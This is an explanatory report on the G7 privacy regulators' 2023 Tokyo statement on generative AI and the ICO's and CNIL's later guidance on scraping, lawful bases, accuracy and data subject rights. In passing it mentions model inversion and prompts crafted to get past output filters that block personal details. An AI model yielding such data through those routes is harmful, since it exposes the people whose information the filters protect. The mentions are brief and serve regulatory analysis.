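# ICO and CNIL guidance on generative AI and the G7 Tokyo statement

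## What did the G7 privacy authorities say about generative AI in Tokyo in 2023?

The privacy regulators of the G7 countries jointly issued the Tokyo statement, formally the Statement on Generative AI, on 21 June 2023. The three-page statement sets out their data protection concerns about generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other content on request. Two of the regulators, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and France's Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), have since published far more detailed guidance on what the law requires of developers of such systems, especially when collecting training data.

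The regulators meet once a year as the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities Roundtable. According to the CNIL's *G7 2026* (2026), the roundtable dates to 2021 and its members are the authorities of the seven G7 countries (the United States, Canada, Japan, the UK, France, Germany and Italy) and the EU. The US member is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is mainly a consumer protection and competition agency. Tanno Mieko, chairperson of Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission, led the third meeting, in Tokyo on 20 and 21 June 2023. According to the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Communiqué* (2023), the members had set up working groups on cross-border data flows, emerging technologies and enforcement. The ICO and the CNIL co-chaired the group on data flows. Canada's privacy commissioner chaired the one on emerging technologies, which planned to take up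 generative AI.

Several members had already taken action over OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that hosted a symposium with the regulators the day after the meeting, describes these cases in *The First Japan Privacy Symposium* (2023). In March the Italian authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of users in Italy. Canada opened an investigation in May, and in June the Japanese commission warned the company by letter, particularly about sensitive data. The Garante's vice president, Ginevra Cerrina Feroni, told the symposium that it issued the order because of too little transparency, doubt about the legal ground for using personal data, no workable way for people to exercise their rights, and weak age checks. Transparency, legal grounds and individual rights were also headings in the Tokyo statement.

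### Personal data and the need for a lawful basis

The CNIL applies the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, and the ICO applies the UK's own version of it. Both versions cover personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, whether or not it is public. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, has the main responsibility. A processor handles data only on a controller's instructions.

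Under the GDPR, every use of personal data needs one of six lawful bases: the person's consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's vital interests (in practice, their life), a public task, or the controller's legitimate interests. Some kinds of data, such as data on health or religion, need a further legal condition.

A controller that relies on legitimate interests does not need consent, but it has to pass a three-part test. Suppose a company wants to copy a public discussion forum to train a chatbot. The purpose test requires it to name a specific interest that the chatbot serves. It fails the necessity test if it could reasonably build the same chatbot from licensed text. The balancing test requires it to weigh its interest against the interests, rights and freedoms of the people who wrote on the forum or were discussed there, most of whom will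 never learn of the copying.

Training on web text raises these issues because much of that text is about people. Developers collect much of their training text by web scraping, the automated copying of large amounts of material from websites, which picks up news reports, CVs, and posts about a neighbour or an illness. When the ICO consulted on generative AI in 2024, many developers replied that they did not mean to process personal data and that any such processing was incidental. The ICO rejected this argument in its *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024) because the law applies whatever the developer intended. It also warned companies against checking only for "personally identifiable information", a narrower category than personal data. A post with no name in it can still be personal data if its details let a reader work out who wrote it.

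Deleting the training set may not remove the personal data either. Some developers told the ICO that their models do not "store" personal data. The ICO replied that a model may embed its training data in a retrievable form, but wanted more research on when this happens.

### The eight concerns

The authorities said that "current law applies to generative AI products and uses", even while governments draft laws specific to AI. FTC Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter made the same point at the symposium, saying "AI is not a law-free zone." This position left developers no reason to wait for new legislation, such as the AI Act that the EU was still negotiating in June 2023.

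The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Statement on Generative AI* (2023) gives a non-exhaustive list of eight areas in which risks may arise. The first is legal authority for processing personal information, particularly children's. The regulators applied this separately to the datasets that developers use to train, validate and test models, to people's interactions with the tools, and to the content that the tools generate. A developer with good grounds for keeping a customer's prompts therefore does not automatically have grounds for training on a stranger's blog.

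The authorities raised security concerns about two kinds of attack. In model inversion, an attacker works backwards from a model to extract or reconstruct personal information in its training data. Other attacks defeat a model's safeguards, for example with a prompt that gets past a filter meant to block private details.

The authorities also wanted developers to monitor what their tools generate about people, to keep it accurate, complete, up to date, and free of discriminatory or unlawful effects. A false statement about a real person is therefore a data protection problem as well as a product defect. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, told the symposium that language models "are not an encyclopedia; they are just meant to be fluent".

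The authorities called for transparency about how generative AI tools operate, especially when someone uses them to make or support decisions about individuals. They also called for technical documentation throughout development, so that people can assess whether a tool complies with the law.

The authorities also wanted people to be able to see the information held about them, correct it, have it erased, and refuse decisions made by a machine alone that significantly affect them. These rights had already proved difficult to apply in the Italian case, where, according to Cerrina Feroni, OpenAI let users ask for inaccurate information to be deleted because it said it was technically unable to correct it.

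The remaining two areas were accountability along the supply chain, where one company may build on another's model, and limits on data collection. On collection, the authorities wrote that developers should collect only the personal data necessary "to fulfil the specified task". This rule is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because its developer cannot list in advance everything that customers will do with it. The authorities did not explain how to apply the rule to such models.

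After the list, the authorities said that developers and providers should build privacy into a product from the design stage, an approach known as privacy by design. They should record their choices in a privacy impact assessment, which sets out the risks to people and the measures against them. They should also make it possible for deployers, the organisations that use a model in a product or service, to meet their own legal duties.

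The statement is general, especially on training data. The authorities named legal authority as a concern but did not say which lawful basis, if any, could cover training. The text does not mention consent, legitimate interests or web scraping. The authorities also did not explain how a developer might erase one person's information from a finished model. They called legal authority an area where risks "may arise", which leaves open whether developers have it. The Future of Privacy Forum overstated this when it described the commissioners as concerned that processing "lacks legal authority" at all three stages.

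The breadth of the membership probably explains much of this. In their communiqué from the same meeting, the authorities acknowledged that their privacy laws differ and rest on different domestic principles. Every member could accept the phrase "legal authority", but the FTC, which brings many of its cases under a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, could hardly have endorsed a choice among the GDPR's six lawful bases.

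### What force the texts have

The Tokyo statement is not legally binding. According to the CNIL, the roundtable exists to exchange information and seek common positions "as far as possible". It has no power to fine a company or order it to stop. The authorities wrote that developers "must comply with the existing laws", but those laws already imposed that obligation.

National guidance carries more weight, though it is not law either, only a regulator's explanation of how it interprets the law. The ICO described its 2024 response as giving "clear views on the application of data protection law to specific issues". Marie-Laure Denis, the CNIL's president, answered questions from the French National Assembly in January 2024, before her reappointment. In *Audition de Mme Marie-Laure Denis en vue de sa nomination* (2024), she wrote that guidelines and recommendations are meant to give controllers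 legal certainty and spread good practice, and she classed the CNIL's own as soft law.

Departing from guidance is not in itself illegal, but it is risky for a developer because the regulator that wrote the guidance also investigates complaints and imposes penalties. Denis counted 103 sanctions by the CNIL since 2019 across all sectors, 95 of them fines, for a total of €594 million. A company can challenge a decision in court, where judges can interpret the law differently from the regulator.

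Some respondents to the ICO's consultation relied on court judgments about search engines, which also crawl the web. The ICO replied that the reasoning in those judgments may not apply to generative AI, because a search engine indexes material and lets people have results about them delisted, while a generative model produces new content and its developer offers no comparable remedy.

### Who drew on whom

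Both the ICO and the CNIL had started before Tokyo. On 3 April 2023 the ICO published a blog post, *Generative AI* (2023), with eight questions for organisations that develop or use the technology:

- What is your lawful basis?
- Are you a controller, a joint controller (one that shares the decisions with another organisation) or a processor?
- Have you prepared a data protection impact assessment?
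- How will you ensure transparency?
- How will you mitigate security risks?
- How will you limit unnecessary processing?
- How will you comply with requests from individuals?
- Will you use generative AI to make solely automated decisions?

The ICO added that data protection law still applies to personal information from publicly accessible sources, and that it would ask companies these questions itself.

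Each of the ICO's eight questions has a counterpart in the Tokyo statement, including the mention of model inversion. Lawyers at Covington wrote on their blog, Inside Privacy (2023), that the two texts cover similar topics. The main addition in Tokyo was the concern about inaccurate and discriminatory output, which has no separate question in the ICO's list. The resemblance does not prove that the G7 authorities copied from the ICO, because both lists follow principles common to most data protection laws. Regulators who applied those principles to the same technology in the same spring would have arrived at similar headings.

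The CNIL published its action plan on 16 May 2023, five weeks before the Tokyo statement, so the statement cannot have been its source. In *Artificial intelligence* (2023), the CNIL explained that it wanted to prepare for the coming AI Act and that many stakeholders had told it they were unsure how the GDPR applies to AI, especially to the training of generative models. The international body it mentioned was the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), not the G7. The EU's national regulators agree on common readings of the GDPR through the EDPB, which had set up a working group on OpenAI.

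On 15 June, six days before the Tokyo statement, the ICO published *Don't be blind to AI risks in rush to see opportunity* (2023). It referred back to its April questions and stated that existing laws, including privacy law, apply to generative AI. This was also the central legal position of the Tokyo statement.

The G7 authorities noted that members were investigating generative AI, cooperating on enforcement through a "dedicated task force", publishing guidance, and supporting AI projects through a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator advises selected projects as they develop. They named only the Garante, but the other activities fit what the ICO and the CNIL had described in April and May. The task force matches the EDPB working group, the ICO had offered innovators a place in its sandbox, and the CNIL had already taken 12 health projects and 10 education projects through its own.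 This suggests that the Tokyo statement brought together national and European work already under way.

It is harder to establish whether the statement shaped the later guidance, because there is little written evidence. The ICO cited it once, in a November 2023 presentation that one of its policy officers gave to data protection practitioners, also titled *Generative AI* (2023). A slide on the ICO's response to the technology lists the "Joint statement with G7 Authorities on GenAI" as an activity under joint work, and the ICO drew no legal position from it.

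The ICO opened its five-part consultation in January 2024. In its response that December, it traced the work to the April 2023 questions and did not mention the G7 or the Tokyo statement. It recorded a workshop with the CNIL, whose staff it thanked "for sharing their insights". The CNIL hosts the *Statement on Generative AI* on its website. But when it announced its first recommendations on AI development in June 2024, in *AI* (2024), it traced them to stakeholders' questions and its own plan of May 2023. The documented influence on the ICO's guidance therefore came directly from the CNIL, through that workshop.

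The roundtable has since returned to AI. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Statement on the Role of Data Protection Authorities in Fostering Trustworthy AI* (2024), issued in Rome that October, repeated that current privacy laws apply to generative AI and argued that the authorities should have a central role in AI governance. In Ottawa in June 2025, the members called for technologies that respect people's rights, particularly those of minors, as the CNIL reported in *Responsible innovation and the protection of minors*. By the Paris meeting of June 2026, their attention had moved to deepfakes and agentic AI, meaning systems that act with considerable autonomy. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Communiqué* (2026) does not address the lawful basis for training.

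## What did the ICO ask in 2024, and what did it decide?

Between January and August 2024, the ICO published five calls for evidence on generative AI. In each, it set out a provisional reading of one area of the UK GDPR and asked for arguments and evidence. In its response, published on 12 December 2024, it kept its positions on purpose limitation (the rule against reusing personal data in ways incompatible with the original purpose), accuracy, and the allocation of legal responsibility, but revised those on web scraping and individual rights.

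The ICO received 192 responses from organisations and 22 from members of the public. It also held three roundtables, one each with technology firms, civil society and the creative industries.

| Call for evidence | Month in 2024 | Responses from organisations | Responses from the public | Survey respondents who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis for web scraping | January | 77 | 16 | 19 of 31 |
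| Purpose limitation | February | 46 | 1 | 12 of 16 |
| Accuracy | April | 25 | 1 | 4 of 9 |
| Individual rights | May | 28 | 3 | 3 of 6 |
| Controllership | August | 16 | 1 | 5 of 7 |

The agreement rates are weak evidence of support because they cover only the online survey, and in every call more respondents replied by email. On accuracy, the same number of survey respondents were unsure as agreed. The total of 192 adds together the responses to all five calls, so it counts an organisation once for each call it answered. The creative industries were the largest group in the first four calls but sent only one response to the fifth.

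### Web scraping and the lawful basis

In the ICO's *Generative AI first call for evidence*, the regulator said that five of the six lawful bases were unlikely to be available for training on scraped data. Many respondents questioned this, and the ICO gave its reasons in December:

- Consent is unlikely to work because the developer has no direct relationship with the people whose data it scrapes. They could not have anticipated this use when they posted, and they may be unable to withdraw consent if removing their data means retraining the model.
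- A contract is no help because the person has none with the company doing the scraping.
- No legal obligation requires developers to scrape.
- Training a model does not protect anyone's life, so vital interests do not apply.
- A public task must be set out in law or form part of an official role. Commercial developers have no such task, and the ICO thought it highly unlikely that public sector developers could rely on one.

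Creative organisations had often suggested relying on consent. The ICO added that creators may not be able to consent freely to a more powerful company, and that consent under data protection law differs from permission to use a copyright work.

This leaves legitimate interests. A developer that fails the three-part test therefore has no lawful basis for training on scraped personal data.

The ICO changed its position most on the necessity test. In January it understood that most generative AI training required the volume of data that large-scale scraping provides, and it saw little evidence that smaller, proprietary databases would be enough. Developers agreed, adding that large and varied datasets help to avoid bias and error. Creative organisations said that developers could license material directly from publishers. The ICO accepted that alternatives exist, citing publishers that collect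 personal data directly from people and license it transparently. It now expects developers to explain why they cannot use a source other than scraping.

The ICO put the burden on developers without settling whether they could train a comparable model on licensed data. Such data is clearly available, but the ICO cited no evidence that it would be enough. The ICO also left open how far synthetic data, which an algorithm generates to resemble real data, could fill the gap. In *ICO Publishes Outcomes of GenAI Consultation*, the Skadden lawyers Kirk, Simon and colleagues pointed out that a developer often cannot know in advance how much better a model would be if trained on a large dataset rather than a smaller one.

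### A public forum under the three-part test

The ICO's positions make it fairly clear how it would treat the company that scrapes a public forum to train a chatbot, although it did not publish a full worked example. Suppose the company plans to sell the chatbot to retailers, which will use it to answer customers' questions.

The purpose test is the easiest of the three. The ICO accepted that a developer can have a legitimate business interest in building a model and selling access to it. The developer should still say specifically what the model is for, because a vague purpose makes the other two harder to pass. If it also claims a benefit to society, it needs evidence. The ICO rejected several respondents' argument that all generative AI is innovative and all innovation is good for society.

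For the necessity test, the company has to explain why it could not license the posts from the forum's operator, obtain customer service transcripts or use synthetic text. Its argument would be stronger if it needed discussions of product faults that it could not find elsewhere.

The balancing test is the hardest, because the forum's members do not know about the scraping. The ICO calls this "invisible processing" and treats it as high-risk, since people cannot object to processing they don't know about. In a later call for evidence, it gave the example of someone who posted about a doctor's visit in 2020 and would not expect a company to scrape the post in 2024 to train a model. The forum may also contain leaked information about people who never joined it.

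The company can improve its position by naming the forum as a source, describing the data it took and giving people a prominent way to object. It could also keep the model on its own servers and let retailers query it through an API, a software connection, so that the company can monitor and restrict use. If it released the model for anyone to download, it would lose most of this control. Licence terms could forbid harmful uses, but the company would have to show that users obeyed them. The ICO also wants developers to consider financial harm, such as a fashion model losing work to a digital copy of themselves.

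The post about the doctor contains health data, which is special category data, so the company also needs to meet a condition under Article 9 of the UK GDPR. Civil society groups doubted that developers could ever meet one. The ICO had not consulted on this question and reached no general conclusion, but said it was scrutinising developers' use of such data. Its view that a developer's intentions make no difference also applies to special category data, except when someone could infer a sensitive fact from the data but the developer does not intend to infer it.

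If the company published only a general notice about using public data, it would probably fail the balancing test. The ICO warned that developers "are likely to struggle" when people cannot exercise their rights partly because of poor transparency. Better safeguards would help, but the ICO did not identify any combination that would be enough.

### Purpose limitation

The ICO's *Generative AI second call for evidence* treated collecting a store of scraped data, training a model and building an application as separate purposes. A developer has to define each purpose and explain what personal data is needed for it. "Developing a generative AI model" is too broad because it does not show why the model needs any particular type of data. A developer that reuses a dataset to train another model must also check that the new purpose is compatible with the original one. An important factor is what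 people could reasonably have expected when processing of their data began.

Developers replied that they could not specify every use of a general-purpose model in advance. The law firm Cripps told the ICO that the "old (twentieth century) way" of applying purpose limitation could not work for generative AI because a model responds to unpredictable inputs. The British Copyright Council argued that a developer that had neither informed people nor asked for their consent was highly unlikely to have considered purpose limitation.

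The ICO kept its position. It recognised that purposes are harder to define early in development, but expected developers to consider the model's functions and the types of deployment that could result. The forum company could therefore describe a text model for customer service without naming every future retailer. It is unclear how much detail the ICO would require for a model with hundreds of possible uses. Respondents of all kinds asked for examples, and the ICO said it would consider the request when it next revised its guidance.

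### Accuracy

The ICO's *Generative AI third call for evidence* distinguished the legal duty to keep personal data accurate from statistical accuracy, meaning how often a model's output is correct. It did not require every output to be true. Both the legal duty and the statistical accuracy needed depend on how the model is used. A tool that suggests plots for video games may attach invented facts to real people, but a tool that summarises customer complaints must get the facts about each customer right. If a model is too unreliable for factual tasks, its developer should tell customers and take steps to prevent such uses, for example through contract terms.

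A large developer objected that it could not verify all the personal data in its training set, and that using only accurate data would make the model perform worse. The ICO accepted that verification has limits. It still expected developers to understand how accurate their training data is and to be open about it, since better data can reduce errors even though it does not stop models from generating false information.

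The ICO left two difficult points unanswered. One law firm warned that if disclaimers are enough to comply, developers will have less reason to improve their models. The ICO had also asked how developers reconcile the accuracy principle with giving more weight to forum and social media posts that attract more engagement. A popular post about someone may well be false, but the ICO did not return to the question in its response.

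### Individual rights, output filters and Article 11

In its *Generative AI fourth call for evidence*, the ICO said that people's rights over their personal data apply wherever a company processes it, including in training data, users' prompts, outputs and the model itself. It accepted that a developer probably cannot notify every person in a scraped dataset, which may cover millions or billions of people. The law allows an exception in such cases, but the developer must still publish specific information about its sources and purposes.

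If a member of the forum asks the company to erase their posts, the company can delete them from its stored dataset, but the trained model may have memorised parts of them. Developers told the ICO that retraining was impractical or technically impossible. They proposed using output filters instead, which detect certain text and block or change it before the user sees it.

The ICO replied that filters "may not be sufficient" because they do not remove the data from the model. Civil society groups also doubted that filters work, since users can get round them with carefully worded prompts. The ICO therefore expects developers to be able to act on requests about the training data, and about the model too if it contains personal data.

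No proven method cheaply removes the influence of particular data from a large model. Some respondents suggested machine unlearning, which adjusts the model to do this, but the ICO noted that current techniques do not scale to models of this size. Kirk and colleagues complained that the ICO had told developers their existing methods were insufficient without offering an alternative. Privacy International's *PI response to ICO consultation on data subject rights and generative AI* argued instead that regulators should not permit technologies that cannot uphold people's rights just for the sake of innovation.

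The ICO wrote that without effective tools for handling requests, a developer's processing "may be unlawful", depending on its lawful basis. It also recognised that the right to erasure has limits. The forum company could refuse an erasure request if it had an overriding legitimate interest in continuing to use the posts. The company could not use that argument to refuse a correction if the person had evidence that the data was wrong.

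Technology trade bodies also relied on Article 11 of the UK GDPR, which covers controllers that do not need to identify the people in their data. Such a controller does not have to gather extra information just to identify someone, and if it can show that it cannot identify a person, some of that person's rights do not apply. The trade bodies argued that if a developer cannot tell who the data in a model relates to, the data is not personal.

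The ICO warned developers not to treat Article 11 as a way to avoid their obligations. A developer has to assess each case, show that it cannot identify the person, tell them so and make it easy for them to provide more information. The forum member could send a username and links to old posts, for example. If the company could then find the posts in its dataset, it would have to deal with the request. Finding the person's data in the trained model would be harder, because the model has no comparable index to search.

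### Responsibility along the supply chain

The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* concerned who is responsible when one company deploys another's model. The ICO said this depends on who actually controls the processing, whatever the terms of their contract. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers has usually chosen the training data, the design and many of the safeguards. The deployer may be unable to change or even examine those choices, so the two will often be joint controllers.

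Developers accepted responsibility for training but generally described themselves as processors once a customer deployed the model. Some said they and their customers were more often separate controllers. A trade body worried that in a joint arrangement the stronger company could push its obligations onto the weaker one.

The ICO kept its position and explained that joint controllers do not have to share every duty equally. If a retailer sent customer records to the forum company to adapt the chatbot, and had real control over how the company used them, the company could be a processor. If the company then used those records to improve its own models, it would become a controller for that use. The ICO rejected developers' argument that they should remain processors because their customers also benefit from the improvements.

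A company that downloads an openly released model and modifies it for its own purposes is likely to be a separate controller. The original developer still has to consider whether the model contains personal data before releasing it, because it cannot recall copies afterwards.

### The misconceptions that the ICO rejected

The ICO began its response by correcting seven misconceptions it found in the submissions. Four of them concerned incidental processing, "personally identifiable information", data stored in models, and court rulings on search engines.

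The ICO also rejected the idea that common practice shows what people reasonably expect. Someone who posted years ago for another purpose had no reason to expect scraping, even if scraping is routine among developers. Other respondents argued that data protection law should not complicate AI development, and the ICO answered that the law has no exemption for AI.

The remaining misconception concerned copyright. Many creative organisations argued that unauthorised scraping infringes copyright and is therefore unlawful under data protection law. The ICO agreed that processing which breaches another law also breaches data protection law, but said it had no remit to decide whether a developer had infringed copyright, which was the creative industries' main complaint.

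EU regulators have since been more willing to draw on search engine case law. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for consultation, covers special category data that scrapers collect incidentally. The lawyer Alex Jameson explains in *Mind the gap* (2026) that the draft relies on *GC and Others*, an EU court ruling on search engines. The strict Article 9 prohibition may not apply to such data if the processing resembles a search engine's activity and the developer did not intend to collect the data, could not easily have foreseen collecting it, and takes measures to prevent it from spreading.

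### The evidence behind the decisions

Respondents suggested many technical measures to reduce the risks of scraping, but mostly without enough verifiable evidence for the ICO to judge them. Developers supplied no clear, verifiable evidence of practical ways to fulfil people's rights. The ICO also received little evidence on whether measures such as watermarking, which marks content as AI-generated, are viable.

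This lack of evidence mainly hurts developers, because the law requires controllers to demonstrate that they comply. A developer that cannot show that a safeguard works will struggle to rely on that safeguard in the balancing test. The lack of evidence also makes the ICO's guidance less useful, because the ICO could criticise existing methods but not say which ones would satisfy it.

The evidence on costs was even more limited. About 100 respondents answered at least some of the questions about impact. Of those who said how the proposals would affect their organisation, 35 expected both costs and benefits, 15 expected benefits, nine expected costs, 13 expected neither and 16 were unsure. The most commonly selected benefit was regulatory certainty, chosen by 39 respondents. Twenty expected to spend more time understanding and applying the rules. The ICO thought that restricting the use of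 scraped data would probably be a net cost for developers, but said the sample was too small to draw conclusions about the whole market.

The ICO made no major changes in response to this feedback and suggested that the low response "could imply limited concerns". Respondents may instead have been unable to estimate the effects. None of those who answered the impact questions on purpose limitation could quantify the cost.

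Osborne Clarke's *ICO updates its views on using personal data in generative AI* (2025) describes the response as interim guidance. The ICO had planned to update its main AI guidance after Parliament changed data protection law, but its *AdTech 3.0*, published on 13 November 2026, still listed ICO guidance on AI and automated decision-making as forthcoming.

The ICO put pressure on developers before that update. In *Generative AI developers, it’s time to tell people* (2024), published the same day as the response, Stephen Almond, the ICO's executive director of regulatory risk, reported a "serious lack of transparency" and said the regulator would now focus on organisations "that are not doing enough". By October 2026, ten AI developers had changed their data practices, according to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026).

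## What did the CNIL plan in 2023, and what has it recommended on training data?

In its action plan of 16 May 2023, the CNIL promised practical guidance for organisations that build AI systems, including systems like ChatGPT. It published the guidance in stages between October 2023 and July 2025. Under this guidance, a private company may train a model on scraped personal data without consent, provided it limits what it collects, avoids websites that block scrapers and adds safeguards suited to the risk.

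In *What is the scope of the AI how-to sheets?* (2024), the CNIL told developers that they may depart from its recommendations if they can justify their choices. The sheets also restate GDPR obligations, which developers must follow.

### The action plan and its four strands

The CNIL had set up an AI department in January 2023 and started work on training datasets before it announced the plan. The CNIL organised its work into four strands:

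- Understand how AI systems work and affect people. The AI department and the CNIL's innovation laboratory, LINC, would study scraping, the reuse of what people type into chatbots, bias and security.
- Guide developers towards systems that respect personal data.
- Support innovative companies and researchers in France and Europe.
- Audit AI systems and protect people.

After sandboxes for health and education, the CNIL opened one for AI in public services. In October 2023 the CNIL said this sandbox had three projects, though it gave the number as eight in a news item. It also gave closer legal support to three growing companies, one of which specialised in AI datasets and models, and ran a programme for suppliers of AI video surveillance for the 2024 Olympics.

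The CNIL chose to focus its 2023 audits on AI video surveillance, the use of AI to fight fraud, and complaints, including several about OpenAI. It planned to check whether developers had assessed the risks, informed people, and prepared to handle their requests.

The guidance strand contained six questions about training data. The CNIL answered five of them in its first set of recommendations, published in French on 8 April 2024 and in English on 7 June. Of these, it answered the question on shared responsibility only in part.

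| Question in the May 2023 plan | Main answer |
|---|---|
| How do the rules on scientific research apply to building and reusing datasets? | April 2024 |
| How can the developer of a general-purpose model define a purpose? | April 2024 |
| How do dataset builders, model developers and users share responsibility? | April 2024, in part |
| How should developers select accurate and necessary data? | April 2024 |
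| How should they handle access, correction and objection? | February 2025 |
| How long may they keep training data? | April 2024 |

The CNIL consulted on drafts of this first set from October 2023 and received 43 contributions, 29 of them from for-profit organisations. A second consultation opened on 10 June 2024 and drew 62 contributions, 43 of them from companies, trade bodies and professional advisers and only three from civil society associations. It led to recommendations in 2025 on informing people and handling their rights (7 February), on legitimate interests and web scraping (19 June), and on annotation, security and the legal status of models (22 July).

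All these texts cover the development of AI systems and leave deployment for later. Some contributors objected that many companies adapt an existing model, which blurs the line between the two phases. In its *Summary of contributions* (2024), the CNIL accepted this but kept the division, because building a model from scratch uses the most data.

### Stating a purpose when the uses are unknown

Critics told the CNIL in 2023 that the GDPR's rules on purpose, minimisation and retention would hinder or even prevent AI research. The CNIL replied that a developer does not have to foresee every application of a general-purpose model. According to the CNIL's *AI system development* (2026), an English synthesis of the recommendations, the developer must state the type of system, such as a large language model, and what it will technically be able to do. A purpose stated as "the development and improvement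 of an AI system" is too broad.

The CNIL also encourages developers to describe the riskiest capabilities they can foresee, the functions they have ruled out by design, and how they will release the model. Scientific researchers may start with a looser description and refine it as the project advances. Private research can qualify as scientific if its aim is not solely commercial.

A developer that relies on legitimate interests must also describe the interest it pursues. Several AI companies wanted to do this by naming the type of model and its functions. Researchers and civil society groups answered that building an AI system is too vague to count as an interest. In its summary of the responses on legitimate interests and scraping, *Synthèse des contributions* (June 2025), the CNIL asked for slightly more than the companies wanted, saying that a developer must at least state whether its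 objective is commercial, public or scientific, and whether it is for internal or external use.

### Why the CNIL does not insist on consent

Consent is often the best lawful basis when a developer collects data directly from people who can refuse without losing a service. Like the ICO, the CNIL considers consent usually impractical for data found online, so it expects private developers to consider legitimate interests and apply the three-part test. Public bodies may rely on a public task set out in law. PEReN, a French government centre of expertise on digital platforms, reuses public data in experiments on this basis.

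Civil society groups wanted the CNIL to require consent and argued that data from willing users would be enough to train models. The CNIL replied that the GDPR does not rank the lawful bases, but it did not address whether data from willing users would be enough. A developer needs consent if it cannot meet the conditions for legitimate interests.

In the balancing test, a purely commercial interest that benefits one company weighs less than an interest shared by society. The CNIL kept some risks of later use in the test, such as discrimination caused by an unrepresentative dataset, although some contributors wanted developers to consider only the risks of training. It does not expect developers to anticipate everything that could go wrong after release.

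### Large datasets, reuse and retention

The CNIL considers that data minimisation, the rule that a controller may use only the personal data it needs, does not prevent training on very large datasets. Developers must decide in advance which personal data is useful and then use technical means to collect only that data. When several techniques would achieve similar results, they should choose the one that needs the least personal data, so they should not use deep learning by default.

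In *Development of AI Systems* (2026), a checklist for developers, the CNIL asks them to justify the number of people in a dataset, how far back the data goes and how detailed it is. For example, an age range may be enough instead of a date of birth. The CNIL also suggests a trial run with synthetic or anonymised data, and regular reviews to remove data that is no longer needed.

This advice fits a narrow system better than a general-purpose one. Contributors pointed out that it is hard to say which data is irrelevant to a model meant to handle almost any subject. The CNIL insisted on precise collection criteria and the deletion of unnecessary data, but did not explain how to define relevance for such a model.

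Many developers reuse datasets that others have compiled. They do not have to establish that the original compiler met every GDPR obligation, but must avoid a dataset that is manifestly unlawful, such as one built from a data leak. The CNIL recommends checking that:

- the description of the dataset gives its source
- the dataset does not come from a crime, and no authority has banned its use
- the documentation of how the data was collected leaves no glaring doubt about its lawfulness
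- it contains no sensitive data or data about offences, or the developer has made further checks.

A company that reuses its own customers' data for training must assess whether training is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data, unless it told customers about this use at the outset, has their consent or has a legal authorisation.

The CNIL set no maximum retention period. Developers must set a period for each phase of a project and tell people how long it is. When development ends, they should delete or archive the data unless they need it to maintain or improve the product, in which case they should store it separately and restrict access. In 2023 the CNIL accepted that long periods can be justified for datasets that require large investments or become standards in the field.

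### What the CNIL requires of scrapers

Whether scraping is lawful depends on how a developer does it. In the English version of its scraping sheet, *The legal basis of legitimate interest* (2026), the CNIL warned that people who feel watched may censor what they write online. It has called for a specific law, including in a December 2022 opinion, and wrote its conditions to apply in the absence of one.

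The CNIL derives the obligatory measures mainly from data minimisation. The additional safeguards help a developer pass the balancing test. *Development of an AI system*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, gives many of the examples from the CNIL's June 2025 text.

| Issue | Obligatory | Additional safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Set precise collection criteria in advance | Collect only pages that anyone can read without an account, where people know their data is public |
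| Intrusive data | Filter out unnecessary categories, such as bank or location data; if filters cannot do this, exclude types of site, such as those used mainly by minors | Exclude a list of sites by default, such as health forums, pornographic sites and genealogy databases |
| Sites that object | Skip sites that refuse scraping through robots.txt or a CAPTCHA | Also respect refusals in terms of service |
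| After collection | Delete irrelevant data as soon as it is identified | Anonymise or pseudonymise the rest immediately and prevent re-identification |
| People's control | | Publicise the scraping widely and let people object in advance without giving a reason |

After the consultation, the CNIL required developers to respect robots.txt files, which specify the parts of a site automated visitors may visit, and CAPTCHAs, which are tests meant to keep those visitors out. It did so because both are widespread and clearly express a site's refusal. It still only recommends respecting terms of service, except where they bind the developer by contract. One contributor had said that developers could not detect refusals written only in such terms.

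Ignoring terms of service is still risky because the CNIL lists them among the restrictions that put scraping outside people's reasonable expectations. Those expectations count in the balancing test. The other safeguards are not mandatory in themselves either, but a developer may need one or more of them to pass that test. Contributors complained that this was unclear, and the CNIL replied that the need for each measure depends on the case.

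Suppose again that a company wants to train a customer service chatbot on a public forum. If the forum's robots.txt file refuses scraping, the company must leave it out. If the forum permits scraping and anyone can read it, the company could collect discussions of product faults, filter out bank details and remove usernames straight away. It should normally avoid a forum about illness.

These rules give more control to the forum's operator than to its members. Romain Darous, an engineer in the CNIL's AI department, explains why in *S’opposer à la collecte de données par des robots moissonneurs* (2026). Tools such as robots.txt apply to a page or a type of content, so an individual cannot use them to object, and scrapers do not always obey them. Technical barriers can fail and may inconvenience or intrude on ordinary visitors. An effective opt-out for individuals has yet to be developed.

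### Objections to the scraping rules

Several contributors wanted the CNIL to ban scraping, or at least to rule out legitimate interests as the legal basis for it. Most of those who discussed expectations said people do not expect developers to scrape their posts, and some added that nobody could have foreseen it before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The CNIL kept its case-by-case approach but added criteria, including the type of site, the type of post and any restrictions on access.

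Sensitive data caused a sharper disagreement. The CNIL relied on *GC and Others*, the EU court ruling on search engines, to conclude that collecting some sensitive data by accident is not automatically unlawful. The scraper must avoid targeting such data, take all available measures to exclude it and delete it on discovery, unless an exception in Article 9 of the GDPR applies. Opponents argued that the court had relied on search engines' role in informing the public, which AI developers do not share. They also noted that European regulators disagreed about the ruling. The CNIL kept its interpretation and did not address the argument about search engines' role in its summary.

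One civil society association argued that developers cannot reliably tell sensitive data from other data, and so should not process personal data from the web on a large scale. The CNIL partly addresses this by requiring developers to exclude whole types of site when filters do not work. This can keep out health forums, but it would miss a remark about someone's illness on a gardening site.

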